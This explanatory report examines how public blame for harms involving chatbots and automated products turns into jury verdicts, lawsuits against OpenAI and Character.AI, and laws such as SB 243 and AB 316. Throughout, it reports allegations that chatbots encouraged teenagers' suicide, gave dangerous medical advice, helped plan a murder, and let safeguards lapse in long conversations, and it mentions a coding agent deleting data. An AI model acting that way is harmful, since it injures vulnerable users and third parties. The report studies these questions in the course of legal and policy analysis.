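The jury also judged Tesla more harshly than its share of the fault suggests. Although the driver got twice as much of the fault, the jury ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which courts use to punish a defendant and deter others. This was on top of Tesla's part of the compensation, which was $19.5 million for Naibel Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Dillon Angulo.

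Tesla asked the court to overturn the verdict later that month, arguing that letting it stand would "chill innovation" and harm road safety (Fortune, 2025). Tesla also objected that jurors had heard Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot. Judge Beth Bloom rejected the request in February 2026, concluding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal). This means that a reasonable jury could have reached the verdict, though another jury might have chosen a figure other than 33%.

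The amount could still fall on appeal. Particle.news' *Judge Upholds $243 Million Verdict Finding Tesla Partly Liable* reports that Tesla says a pretrial agreement caps punitive damages at three times its share of the compensation. The plaintiffs dispute this. If Tesla is right, the punitive damages would fall to about $128 million and the total judgment to about $170 million, without changing who was at fault.

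### A young user and two platforms

The Tesla case involved bystanders, but many of the chatbot lawsuits concern harm to users. A social-media trial in Los Angeles also concerned harm to a user. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, had used social media compulsively as a small child and later had depression and anxiety. She sued Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube.

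In March 2026 a jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed their products in ways that encouraged addictive use. Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) reports that the jury assigned 70% of the compensation to Meta and 30% to Google. The jury also found that both companies had acted with malice and divided the punitive damages in the same proportions.

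| | Tesla, August 2025 | Meta and Google, March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who was harmed | Two bystanders | The user |
| How the jury divided responsibility | Driver 67%, Tesla 33% | Meta 70%, Google 30% |
| Compensation the companies owed | $42.6 million | $3 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $3 million |
| Punitive damages for each dollar of compensation | About $4.70 | $1 |

The reported split assigns no share of the blame to Kaley or her family. The jurors may have thought them blameless, or may have been asked only about the companies. In either case, the 70% does not show that the jury blamed Meta more heavily than the Florida jury blamed Tesla, because Meta was compared with another company and Tesla with a driver who had taken his eyes off the road.

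Meta's defence resembled the one OpenAI has used about suicide. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) quotes Meta's view that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". The jury found that the products had substantially contributed to Kaley's condition, and it didn't have to find that an app was the only cause. A family suing over a chatbot might similarly admit that a teenager had other troubles and still win.

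Kaley's age probably helped her. People expect little self-control from a small child, and in the Path Model a party with less capacity to prevent harm deserves less blame. A jury might be much harsher on a 40-year-old who used the same product. McGee was an adult with a clear duty to watch the road, and his jury assigned him most of the fault.

Both companies said they would appeal. The verdict came from a bellwether trial, a test case that helps the two sides estimate what similar claims are worth. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*, note that the verdict could influence thousands of other lawsuits. The day before the verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from child predators. Meta's two losses in two days suggest that the Los Angeles result wasn't an isolated case, though the cases involved different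 harms.

### Why a verdict isn't a poll

Few disputes reach a jury, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Jury Service Boosts Public Trust in Courts, But Fewer Americans Are Serving* describes jury trials as increasingly rare. Tesla's case went to trial after the company turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026). If Tesla had accepted, there would be no verdict showing how a jury divided the fault. Companies have a reason to settle the cases that look worst for them, so verdicts are a poor sample of all harms.

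Jurors aren't a random sample of the public either, because lawyers question potential jurors and can have some of them removed. DOAR's findings on age and AI use can help lawyers decide whom to remove. A company's lawyers may prefer people who use chatbots every day, whom a family's lawyers may try to keep off the jury.

The jurors who remain learn far more than a poll respondent or a participant in a vignette experiment. A vignette usually states as fact who did what, while at a trial the two sides contest the facts and jurors must decide which witnesses and documents to believe. In a chatbot case, jurors could see much more of a user's conversations than the excerpts newspapers print.

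Jurors also have to apply the judge's instructions, even if their own moral view is different. One member of the Los Angeles jury said they had followed the law as the court presented it. Another, Victoria, said of the companies, "We wanted them to feel it." These remarks don't necessarily conflict, because punitive damages are meant to punish. But $2.1 million in punitive damages is tiny for a company of Meta's size, so the amount is a poor measure of the jurors' anger.

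Deliberation makes it even harder to predict verdicts from polls. Suppose two-thirds of the public would side with a family, roughly the proportion in DOAR's survey, and a court picks 12 jurors from the public at random. In a California civil trial, nine of the 12 must agree. About 39% of these juries would start with at least nine votes for the family, and fewer than 1% with at least nine for the company. In the remaining 60%, neither side would have enough votes until someone changed their mind. Federal civil juries normally have to be unanimous, and fewer than 1% of these juries would start out unanimous.

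The Los Angeles jury reached its verdict on the ninth day of deliberations, so its members had plenty of time to persuade each other. Poll respondents don't have to defend their answers to anyone, and neither did the mock jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' study, who apportioned fault alone. The study therefore resembles a trial more in its questions than in its setting.

A good poll is a better estimate of public opinion than a verdict. The Florida jury's 67% was one small group's judgment of one crash, and another jury might have chosen 50% or 80%. Verdicts are better evidence of how people assign blame when they have heard both sides and their decision will cost someone money.

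### Has a chatbot-death case reached a verdict?

No court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by October 25, 2026, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026). This review of court records includes settlements by Character.AI but no jury verdict. It covers federal dockets and attorneys general's websites, so it could miss a case in a state court, where some families have sued OpenAI. However, a verdict against a leading AI company would probably have made national news.

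Psychiatric Times (2026) suggests that the social-media verdicts hint at how juries will treat chatbot companies. The verdicts are useful as evidence that jurors will blame a company for a product's design even when the person it harmed chose to keep using it. Chatbot companies have argued that the law protecting websites from liability for what their users post should also protect chatbots. The verdicts provide little evidence about whether that argument will succeed, because deciding what the law covers is mainly a judge's job.

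A chatbot-suicide trial would raise some harder questions for jurors. Suicide usually has several causes, and jurors would have to decide how much the conversations contributed without hearing from the user, who could have said the most about it. But they might have chat logs showing what the chatbot wrote to the user, which could be more direct evidence than the hours a child spent on Instagram. Polls suggest that many jurors would start out sympathetic to the family, but it is still unknown how many would stay sympathetic after hearing the company's case.

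## How does public blame reach the courts?

Before a jury can judge a chatbot company, lawyers have to turn a family's accusation into a claim that courts recognise. Some blame doesn't fit any such claim, so a company may not have to pay even though most people would condemn it. A company may also have to pay even if it wasn't careless.

### From accusation to claim

Adam Raine's parents use most of the available claims in their *First Amended Complaint* against OpenAI.

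| Claim | In everyday terms | What the plaintiff must prove | The Raines' version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence | "They were careless" | The company owed users reasonable care, fell short of it and so helped cause the harm | OpenAI cut safety testing short and let ChatGPT continue conversations about suicide |
| Design defect | "They shouldn't have built it like that" | The product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or its risks outweighed its benefits, and the design helped cause the harm | ChatGPT could block requests that broke copyright but did not end conversations about self-harm |
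| Failure to warn | "Nobody told us" | The company knew or could have known of a danger, gave no adequate warning, and a warning would have made a difference | His parents would have prevented or monitored his use |
| Deceptive practices | "They said it was safe" | The company did business in an unlawful or unfair way, or in a way likely to mislead the public | OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while knowing that its safeguards weakened in long conversations |

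Negligence is the legal theory closest to ordinary blame. A plaintiff has to show that the company had a duty and could have foreseen the harm, which are much like obligation and capacity in the Path Model. Under strict liability, a court looks at the product, so a company can lose even if it took reasonable care. The Raines claim defective design and failure to warn under both theories, so they could still win under strict liability if a jury decides that OpenAI was careful.

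California law also helps plaintiffs who argue that a design's risks outweigh its benefits. Once they show that the design helped cause the harm, the company has to prove that the benefits were greater. This matters to families because they don't have the company's test results.

The deceptive-practices claim is of little use to a family in California because it mainly recovers money that customers paid there. It is much more useful to a state, which can seek penalties for misleading the public and usually doesn't have to prove what caused any particular death.

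### Why causation is hardest to prove after a suicide

American courts long treated suicide as the person's own act and so did not hold liable anyone who had carelessly contributed to it. They made exceptions for those with a special duty to protect the person, such as hospitals and jailers. A chatbot company doesn't obviously belong in that group, so families who sue have to persuade a court that the suicide was a foreseeable result of how the company designed its product.

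Plaintiffs also have to show that the chatbot contributed to the harm. In California, a product's design has to be a "substantial factor" in the harm. It doesn't have to be the only cause, but it normally doesn't qualify as a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

Suppose jurors think that a user would have had a 40% chance of surviving if the chatbot had ended the conversation. The user's family would normally lose, because a civil plaintiff has to show that ending the conversation would more likely than not have prevented the death. If the jurors put the chance at 60%, the family could recover compensation for the whole death. Nobody can estimate such a chance precisely for one person, and chat logs don't show what the user would have done without reading the chatbot's messages.

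A failure-to-warn claim adds further uncertain steps. The parents would have had to notice the warning and act on it, and the teenager would have had to stop rather than turn to another chatbot. The Raines' claim that they would have stepped in is plausible, but any parent would believe that afterwards.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son Sewell Setzer's death was the first major test of these claims. In October 2024, she sued Character.AI's developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case in January 2025, according to filings cited in Garcia's (2025) US Senate testimony. It argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred her claims.

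The Dispatch explains that a judge ruling on a request to dismiss a case assumes everything the plaintiff alleges is true and asks whether the plaintiff could then win. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let the wrongful-death, negligence and product-liability claims continue. MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025) reports that she dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress because none of the alleged conduct was outrageous enough. That claim was the closest to moral condemnation, since an angry member of the public might well have called the company's conduct outrageous.

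Supporters on both sides overstated parts of the ruling. Judge Conway wrote only that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, which left the question open. Garcia's lawyers nevertheless declared in Tech Justice Law's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) that the First Amendment "does not apply here". FIRE, a free-speech group, complains in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that her analysis was cursory.

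Lawyers also disagree about whether Conway decided that a chatbot is a product. Garcia's lawyers wrote that she had, while a legal analysis on Mondaq describes the question as still open. In the passage quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Conway treated the app as a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, and not from the ideas or expressions within it.

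The distinction between a chatbot's design and what it expresses affects how lawyers can use chat logs. Newspapers quote the chatbot's most disturbing replies, but lawyers who only repeat them in a complaint are challenging what the chatbot expressed. Their claim is safer if they trace the replies to a decision about the product, such as leaving out an age check. Judge Conway accepted that link in Setzer's case, reasoning that the alleged defects had made the harmful conversations possible.

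Google stayed in the case partly because its employees had allegedly raised concerns in 2021 about how users might interpret such a system's output. Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the judge could not yet consider what Google had done about those concerns.

In January 2026, news broke that the defendants were likely to settle with Garcia and other families. Character.AI and the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represented the families, issued a joint statement praising the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on teenagers' safety. Calvert (2026) notes in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* that the settlements would leave the main legal questions unanswered. He thinks the First Amendment protects what chatbots write. If higher courts agree, most claims about a chatbot's words will fail, however many people blame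 the company.

### The suits against OpenAI

The Raines sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. In their amended complaint, they allege that OpenAI deliberately weakened its safeguards. They say that in May 2024 it replaced a rule against discussing self-harm with an instruction to keep the conversation going, and that in February 2025 it removed self-harm from a list of disallowed content. If a jury accepts this, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that the danger was unforeseeable, because a company that removes a safeguard has presumably considered its purpose. Deliberate disregard for users' safety would also support punitive damages.

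On November 6, 2025, the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven more suits. Four concerned suicides and three concerned people who had survived delusions or other psychological harm. The firms then asked for one judge to manage these cases together with the Raines' case.

The law firms' petition to coordinate the cases shows how lawyers present different tragedies as similar. It attributes "AI-related delusional disorder" to all eight users, including Raine, although his parents' complaint is mainly about how ChatGPT responded to his suicidal thoughts. The firms had good reason to stress the similarities, because a court coordinates cases only if they share important questions.

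OpenAI supported the request to coordinate the cases, while the Raines and the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her, opposed it. Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) granted the request on February 3 for twelve cases, together called JCCP No. 5431. The order lets one judge decide shared questions before trial, but it doesn't merge the cases into a single trial. It also paused all twelve until a coordinating judge took over. OpenAI had separately asked for a pause, and the Raines, who had sued first, probably had the most to lose from a delay.

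Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported. The estate of her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, also sued OpenAI in federal court. OpenAI argued that the Adams case, in state court, made the federal one unnecessary. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal suit, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In a passage quoted by Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he doubted that the state case would resolve everything. A jury could, for example, decide that ChatGPT contributed to Adams's killing but not to Soelberg's own death. The procedural ruling did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

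States then began to sue too. Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in the spring. The state filed a civil suit in June. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed suit. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the main accusation is that OpenAI deceived the public, and especially parents, by saying its products were safe when they were not. The states cite suicides, violence, and bad medical and tax advice as examples. Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

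The San Francisco cases were still under way on December 1, 2026, when KQED wrote that the families were learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

### Blaming the user

In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI argued that Adam Raine's own conduct had caused or contributed to his death. It cited his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause*. OpenAI also pointed out that its terms forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

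OpenAI's misuse argument offended many people. Futurism called it shocking, and PC Gamer found it unbelievable that OpenAI would base any part of its defence on a breach of its terms. But the filing doesn't show that OpenAI would make misuse its main argument at trial, because lawyers tend to list every defence they might need. A defendant that leaves one out of its answer may lose the right to use it later.

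Misuse looks weak as a complete defence here. In California, it defeats a product claim only if the use was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI's rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm and the 377 messages its systems identified both suggest that it did foresee this use. Its terms of use may not help much either, because Raine was a minor and California generally lets minors cancel contracts. They are even less useful against someone like Suzanne Adams, who never took part in the conversations.

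Blaming the user is more promising as a partial defence. A California jury can reduce the compensation by the user's share of fault, even in a product-liability case. If Raine worked around safety filters, as OpenAI says, jurors could assign him some of the fault. But they would have to judge him against a reasonable 16-year-old, so an adult who did the same thing might receive a larger share.

### Blaming other causes and other people

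In its answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI also cites Raine's existing problems and ChatGPT's repeated advice to seek help. This is its stronger argument because it disputes whether ChatGPT caused his death. The family can reply that a victim's unusual vulnerability doesn't excuse a defendant, but that doesn't help them if jurors think Raine would probably have died anyway.

Companies can also blame the parents. In California, a parent's carelessness can reduce the damages that parent recovers for a child's death. The Raines anticipate this argument in their complaint by alleging that parents could not see their children's conversations and had no reason to suspect the danger. Mathias Habib's father told reporters something similar, but in the Raines' lawsuit the claim also protects the family's compensation.

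In cases of violence, the attacker is the obvious person to blame. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports on a widow's suit against OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. American law generally supports this position, because people don't have to protect others from someone else's crime unless they have a special relationship with the attacker or the victim. California's courts made an exception for therapists whose patients threaten an identifiable person, but it is unclear whether they would extend it to chatbots.

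What the company knew could make a large difference. Families of victims of the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, say that OpenAI failed to report the attacker even though it had flagged her account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Michigan Public (2026). If so, OpenAI can't easily claim it had no warning. The families would still have to show that it had a legal duty to report her and that a report would have prevented the attack.

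OpenAI has also made a free speech argument in the Florida State University case, and the widow replies that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Unlike the arguments about causation and duty, this one doesn't require OpenAI to blame anyone else.

### Blaming the machine

Air Canada is the best-known company to have tried blaming its chatbot. In 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said customers could apply for the discount after buying a ticket. The airline's policy did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

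In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot. Air Canada had in effect argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called a remarkable submission. The tribunal held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. Air Canada also tried to blame the customer, Moffatt, by pointing out that the chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal rejected this argument too, because Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another.

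The airline had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. A small-claims decision from one Canadian province doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault. Accepting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible would leave customers with nobody to sue, because a chatbot has no money and can't appear in court. California has since barred a similar defence by statute.

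A company can still make the milder argument that a harm was a technical failure. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The Raines call this explanation a distraction from the company's deliberate choices, but it could also help their case. Under strict liability, a safety feature that stops working during normal use is evidence of a defect, whether or not anyone intended the failure.

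### How much pressure do the lawsuits create?

The lawsuits now extend beyond suicide and delusions. A college student's family blames ChatGPT for his fatal overdose (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, 2026). A pastor says its medical advice made him delay treatment for a blood clot (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). A woman with epilepsy died after ChatGPT allegedly gave her a plan for reducing her medication (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Another claim is that ChatGPT helped a woman plan to kill her husband (Law360, *ChatGPT Murder Plot*).

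Counting only the cases mentioned here, OpenAI has faced at least 39 suits:

| Subject | Suits |
| --- | --- |
| Cases coordinated in San Francisco in February 2026 | 12 |
| States' consumer-protection and related claims | 9 |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting | 7 |
| Private suits filed on October 13 and 14, 2026, including one over children's data | 5 |
| Medical or drug advice | 3 |
| Florida State University shooting | 1 |
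| Soelberg's estate | 1 |
| Alleged murder plot | 1 |

The total of 39 suits exaggerates how many people independently decided to sue, because 22 of them came in three batches: seven in November 2025, seven over Tumbler Ridge and eight from the states in October. The eight states share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages. Each suit is still a separate risk for OpenAI, because a judge in Iowa might allow a claim that a judge in Kansas rejects.

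Lawsuits can also force companies to disclose internal documents. The law firms behind the November suits expect to question at least 20 OpenAI employees and obtain terabytes of records. So far, companies have yet to face most of this pressure. The coordination order temporarily blocked new motions over evidence, and *Garcia* settled before a trial could examine what Character.AI and Google knew. Disclosure can be hard on families too. Futurism describes OpenAI's lawyers as making "hair-raising demands" of the Raines, and the prospect of such demands could discourage others from suing.

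A family that settles gets compensation without waiting years or risking defeat, and the company may change its product. But a settlement sets no precedent, so the next family has to argue again about whether a chatbot is a product and whether its output is speech.

A few specialist firms bring many of these lawsuits. The Social Media Victims Law Center opened in 2021 to sue social-media companies and later brought *Garcia* with the Tech Justice Law Project. By November 2025 the two firms had six cases against Character.AI and seven against OpenAI, and said they were investigating dozens of other possible claims. Other firms advertise for clients. In one notice, quoted by Calvert, a firm says that chatbots "allegedly engaged in predatory behavior" and invites anyone harmed to get in touch. Such advertising helps people who didn't know they had a claim, but it also makes the number of suits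 a poor measure of how often chatbots cause harm.

### Public blame or legal opportunity?

If public blame were the main reason for these lawsuits, the deaths that upset people most should lead to suits wherever they happen. If legal opportunity mattered more, suits should concentrate where experienced lawyers are available, judges have allowed similar claims and the defendant can pay.

Whether public blame leads to a lawsuit depends largely on whether the family has a good opportunity to sue. The Belgian man's death in 2023 received wide coverage and his widow blamed the chatbot, but no comparable, well-known lawsuit followed. The app came from a small company, and no American judge had yet let such a case proceed. By contrast, Habib's parents live in Lebanon but sued in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based and a coordinated proceeding already existed.

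The chatbot suits also borrow heavily from those against social-media companies. On November 5, 2025, a California judge again refused to let those companies use the federal law that protects websites from liability for users' posts, and sent three cases to trial (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*). The ruling didn't cause the seven suits filed against OpenAI the next day, which the lawyers must have prepared earlier, but the same firms had spent years developing the argument that a harmful online service is a defective product. Bernard and Hendrix similarly suggest that the states' August 2026 settlement with Meta encouraged them to sue OpenAI.

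The available legal claims also limit whom a family can blame in a complaint. Parents don't sue themselves, so a family may see other causes even if its complaint names only OpenAI and its executives.

Many bereaved families never sue, and those who do have to make private conversations public and face questions about their own conduct. A strong belief that the company was at fault may make them willing to accept that. Public blame also makes a claim more valuable, because a company that expects jurors to sympathise with the family has more reason to settle. A Californian lawyer quoted by Crowell & Moring expects wrongful-death verdicts to keep rising as "public sentiment increasingly favors holding corporations accountable". This is one lawyer's forecast, but it is consistent with the polls.

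Public opinion's influence is easiest to see in the state suits. Voters elect the attorneys general of all nine states that have sued OpenAI, and six of the eight offices that filed on October 14 were on the ballot less than three weeks later. An attorney general takes little political risk by suing a company that most voters already hold responsible. But the other two offices, Montana's and West Virginia's, had no such election approaching, and the Meta settlement is another possible explanation for the timing.

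Researchers could learn more by checking whether deaths that received national coverage led to lawsuits more often than similar deaths that didn't. They would also need to know which cases lawyers turned down, and law firms have little reason to share that.

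## How has public blame shaped legislation?

Public blame has helped put chatbots on legislators' agenda, but it has had less influence on how strict the resulting laws are. Some of the laws that matter most for AI liability have little connection to the chatbot deaths, and lawmakers began work on some of them before those deaths.

### Companies that offer chatbots

Most of the new American laws put duties on the company that offers a chatbot to the public. The best known is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. Under the law, an "operator" may run a companion chatbot only if it follows a protocol meant to prevent "the production of suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The operator must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them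 at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Companies also keep all their other legal duties, so a family like the Raines could still sue for negligence.

Other states soon followed. According to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by staff of Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), legislators in 34 states proposed about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 had become law by the end of July. Most of the proposals require companies to disclose that the chatbot isn't human, have a plan for users in crisis and report on safety. They usually leave enforcement to the state's attorney general, but California also lets injured people sue.

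### Stopping defendants from blaming the AI

A second California law, AB 316, limits what a defendant can argue in court. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

This covers businesses that use AI as well as those that build it. If car-rental firms sued PocketOS in California, the company could not defend itself by saying that the coding agent had acted on its own. But it could argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, or that Cursor and Railway were more at fault.

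A chatbot company can likewise argue that "any other person or entity", including the user, was at fault, so AB 316 leaves room for the blame leakage that Nguyen and colleagues found. It also doesn't solve the problem that Matthias described. Legislative staff warned in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) that AI can behave in ways its makers can't foresee, which makes it hard for courts to apply rules based on foreseeability and blameworthiness. A company can still use that unpredictability in its defence, as long as it doesn't claim the AI was responsible.

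Some states have denied AI systems legal personhood. Idaho's 2022 law lists artificial intelligence among the things that "shall not be granted personhood", and a 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies from granting or recognising it. These laws rule out the AI as a responsible party without specifying who is responsible instead. Public blame of AI probably had little to do with them. Idaho passed its law before ChatGPT was released, and both states put AI on the same list as animals and parts of the natural environment. Legislators seem mainly to have wanted to stop rivers and forests from gaining legal rights.

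### Dividing fault between developers and deployers

Colorado is unusual in having a rule for dividing fault when one company builds an AI system and another uses it to make decisions about people. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* will apply from January 1, 2027, to decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. If someone sues over unlawful discrimination, "fault shall be allocated among deployers and developers based on their relative fault".

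Suppose a bank's lending software discriminates and costs an applicant $100,000, and a court finds the bank 70% at fault and the developer 30%. The developer would owe $30,000, unless existing law made the two companies jointly liable. If the developer had sold the software only for sorting customers' emails, it would owe nothing under this rule.

Colorado also voids contracts that make one company pay for discrimination the other caused, with an exception for developers whose software the deployer misused. The rule limits the private deals that Nguyen and colleagues expected developers and deployers to make.

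Using the software "does not excuse, justify, or provide a defense" for a breach of a company's other legal obligations. This rule may only partly offset the leniency toward algorithms that Bigman and colleagues found, because jurors could still decide that no intentional discrimination occurred.

Colorado's new AI rule came out of a dispute about regulation, not a death. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the state's original AI law required companies to take reasonable care and assess their systems every year. Legislators dropped both requirements after critics said they would stifle innovation. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reports that technology companies helped negotiate the replacement while the state faced a hostile federal executive order and a lawsuit over the original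 law.

### Makers of defective software

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, even if they were not careless. Its definition of a product includes "electricity, digital manufacturing files, raw materials and software". American judges are still considering whether software counts as a product in the chatbot lawsuits. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law.

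The directive covers death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for a claimant to prove a defect or the causal link, the court can presume either one once the claimant shows that it is likely. This could help a family in a suicide case, although the company could try to rebut the presumption.

Public anger over chatbot deaths can't have prompted this law, because the European Commission proposed it in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and several months before the Belgian man's death. On the same day, the Commission proposed a second directive to make it easier to sue over carelessness involving AI. It dropped that proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, even though the deaths of the Belgian man and Sewell Setzer had been widely covered by then.

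### Did the deaths lead to the chatbot laws?

The evidence that blame influenced lawmakers is strongest for SB 243. AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* dates the bill to January 30, 2025, about three months after Setzer's mother sued Character.AI. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) quotes Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, telling colleagues that after a Florida teenager's death "it became evident just how dangerous this technology can be for children". Committee staff wrote in the same document that recent suicides and cases of self-harm had made action more urgent.

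A death in one state can influence legislators in another. Padilla was writing in California about a boy from Florida. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed chatbot rules in December 2025, but they had not become law by mid-2026, according to Rinkerman's *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (2026).

AB 316 shows how a sponsor can use deaths to defend an existing bill. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell introduced it in January 2025, before Adam Raine died. When committee staff analysed it in June, their main example was Air Canada's chatbot, and they found no case in which a defendant had won by blaming the AI (California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025)). When Newsom signed it in October, after the Raines had sued OpenAI, Krell emphasised cases in which AI "has coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide" (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's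 *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025)).

Concern for children was already part of the AB 316 debate, since two child-safety groups sponsored the bill. But the bill probably didn't need much public anger to pass. The Assembly approved the final version by 78 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316*. In a sponsor's letter published by the University of San Diego (2025), supporters told Newsom that even their opponents agreed with the principle. Industry mainly objected that the bill might stop companies from presenting evidence about causation, foreseeability or other people's fault, but the final law expressly allows all three kinds of evidence.

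States copy chatbot legislation from one another, so the 16 chatbot laws of 2026 were not 16 separate reactions to public blame. JCOTS lists seven states whose proposals followed the model of SB 243. Adapting another state's law is much easier than writing a new one, so a single influential case can affect many states.

### Bereaved parents and Congress

Parents have also influenced which bills members of Congress propose. In September 2025, Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, testified before a US Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. Two weeks later, Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI developers under federal product-liability law. In October, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban minors from using AI companions.

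The timing and subject of both bills suggest that the parents' testimony at least helped Hawley make the case for them, though he might have introduced them without the hearing. The testimony has had less visible effect on what Congress passes. JCOTS found that Congress had enacted no chatbot law by August 2026. The KIDS Act had progressed furthest, passing the House. It would require chatbot companies to give minors crisis resources and remind them to take breaks.

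Congress has also not settled whether states can keep their own AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order discouraging burdensome state laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pre-empt them. One of the chatbot bills, the SAFE BOTs Act, would stop states from passing laws on the matters it covers, so families could lose protections if it passed. The bill had not advanced past introduction by August.

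### What companies and governors removed

If public blame determined what went into these laws, the strictest proposals should have survived. SB 243 lost several of them between its first Senate committee hearing and its signing:

| | April 2025 version | Law signed in October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features that encourage heavy use | Operators must take reasonable steps to prevent unpredictable rewards and pressure to use the chatbot more | No such rule |
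| Outside audits | Required regularly | Not required |
| Three-hourly reminders that the chatbot isn't human | For all users | Only for users the operator knows are minors |
| Annual report | How often users showed suicidal thoughts, and how often the chatbot raised the subject | How often the operator made crisis referrals, and what its protocols are |
| Exemptions | Customer-service bots | Also workplace tools, some video-game characters and some voice assistants |
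| Sexual content for minors | No rule | Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent it |
| Right to sue | Yes | Yes |

The change to the annual report matters because a count of how often a chatbot itself raised suicide would have helped regulators see which products were failing. A count of referrals is harder to interpret, since a high number could mean that a company's safeguards work well or that many of its users are in distress.

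JCOTS reports that industry representatives requested substantial changes, including the exemptions for smart speakers and video games, and that many advocacy groups then withdrew their support. Outside the industry, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation also criticized the April version, arguing that it violated free speech by restricting what chatbots could say to adults as well as children. Some of the cuts may therefore have made the law easier to defend in court.

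A bill can fail even when there are victims whose families could testify. On the day Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed AB 1064, which would have banned companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm. He said the bill might keep minors from using such tools at all. A year earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. That bill had no such victims because it concerned disasters that had not yet happened.

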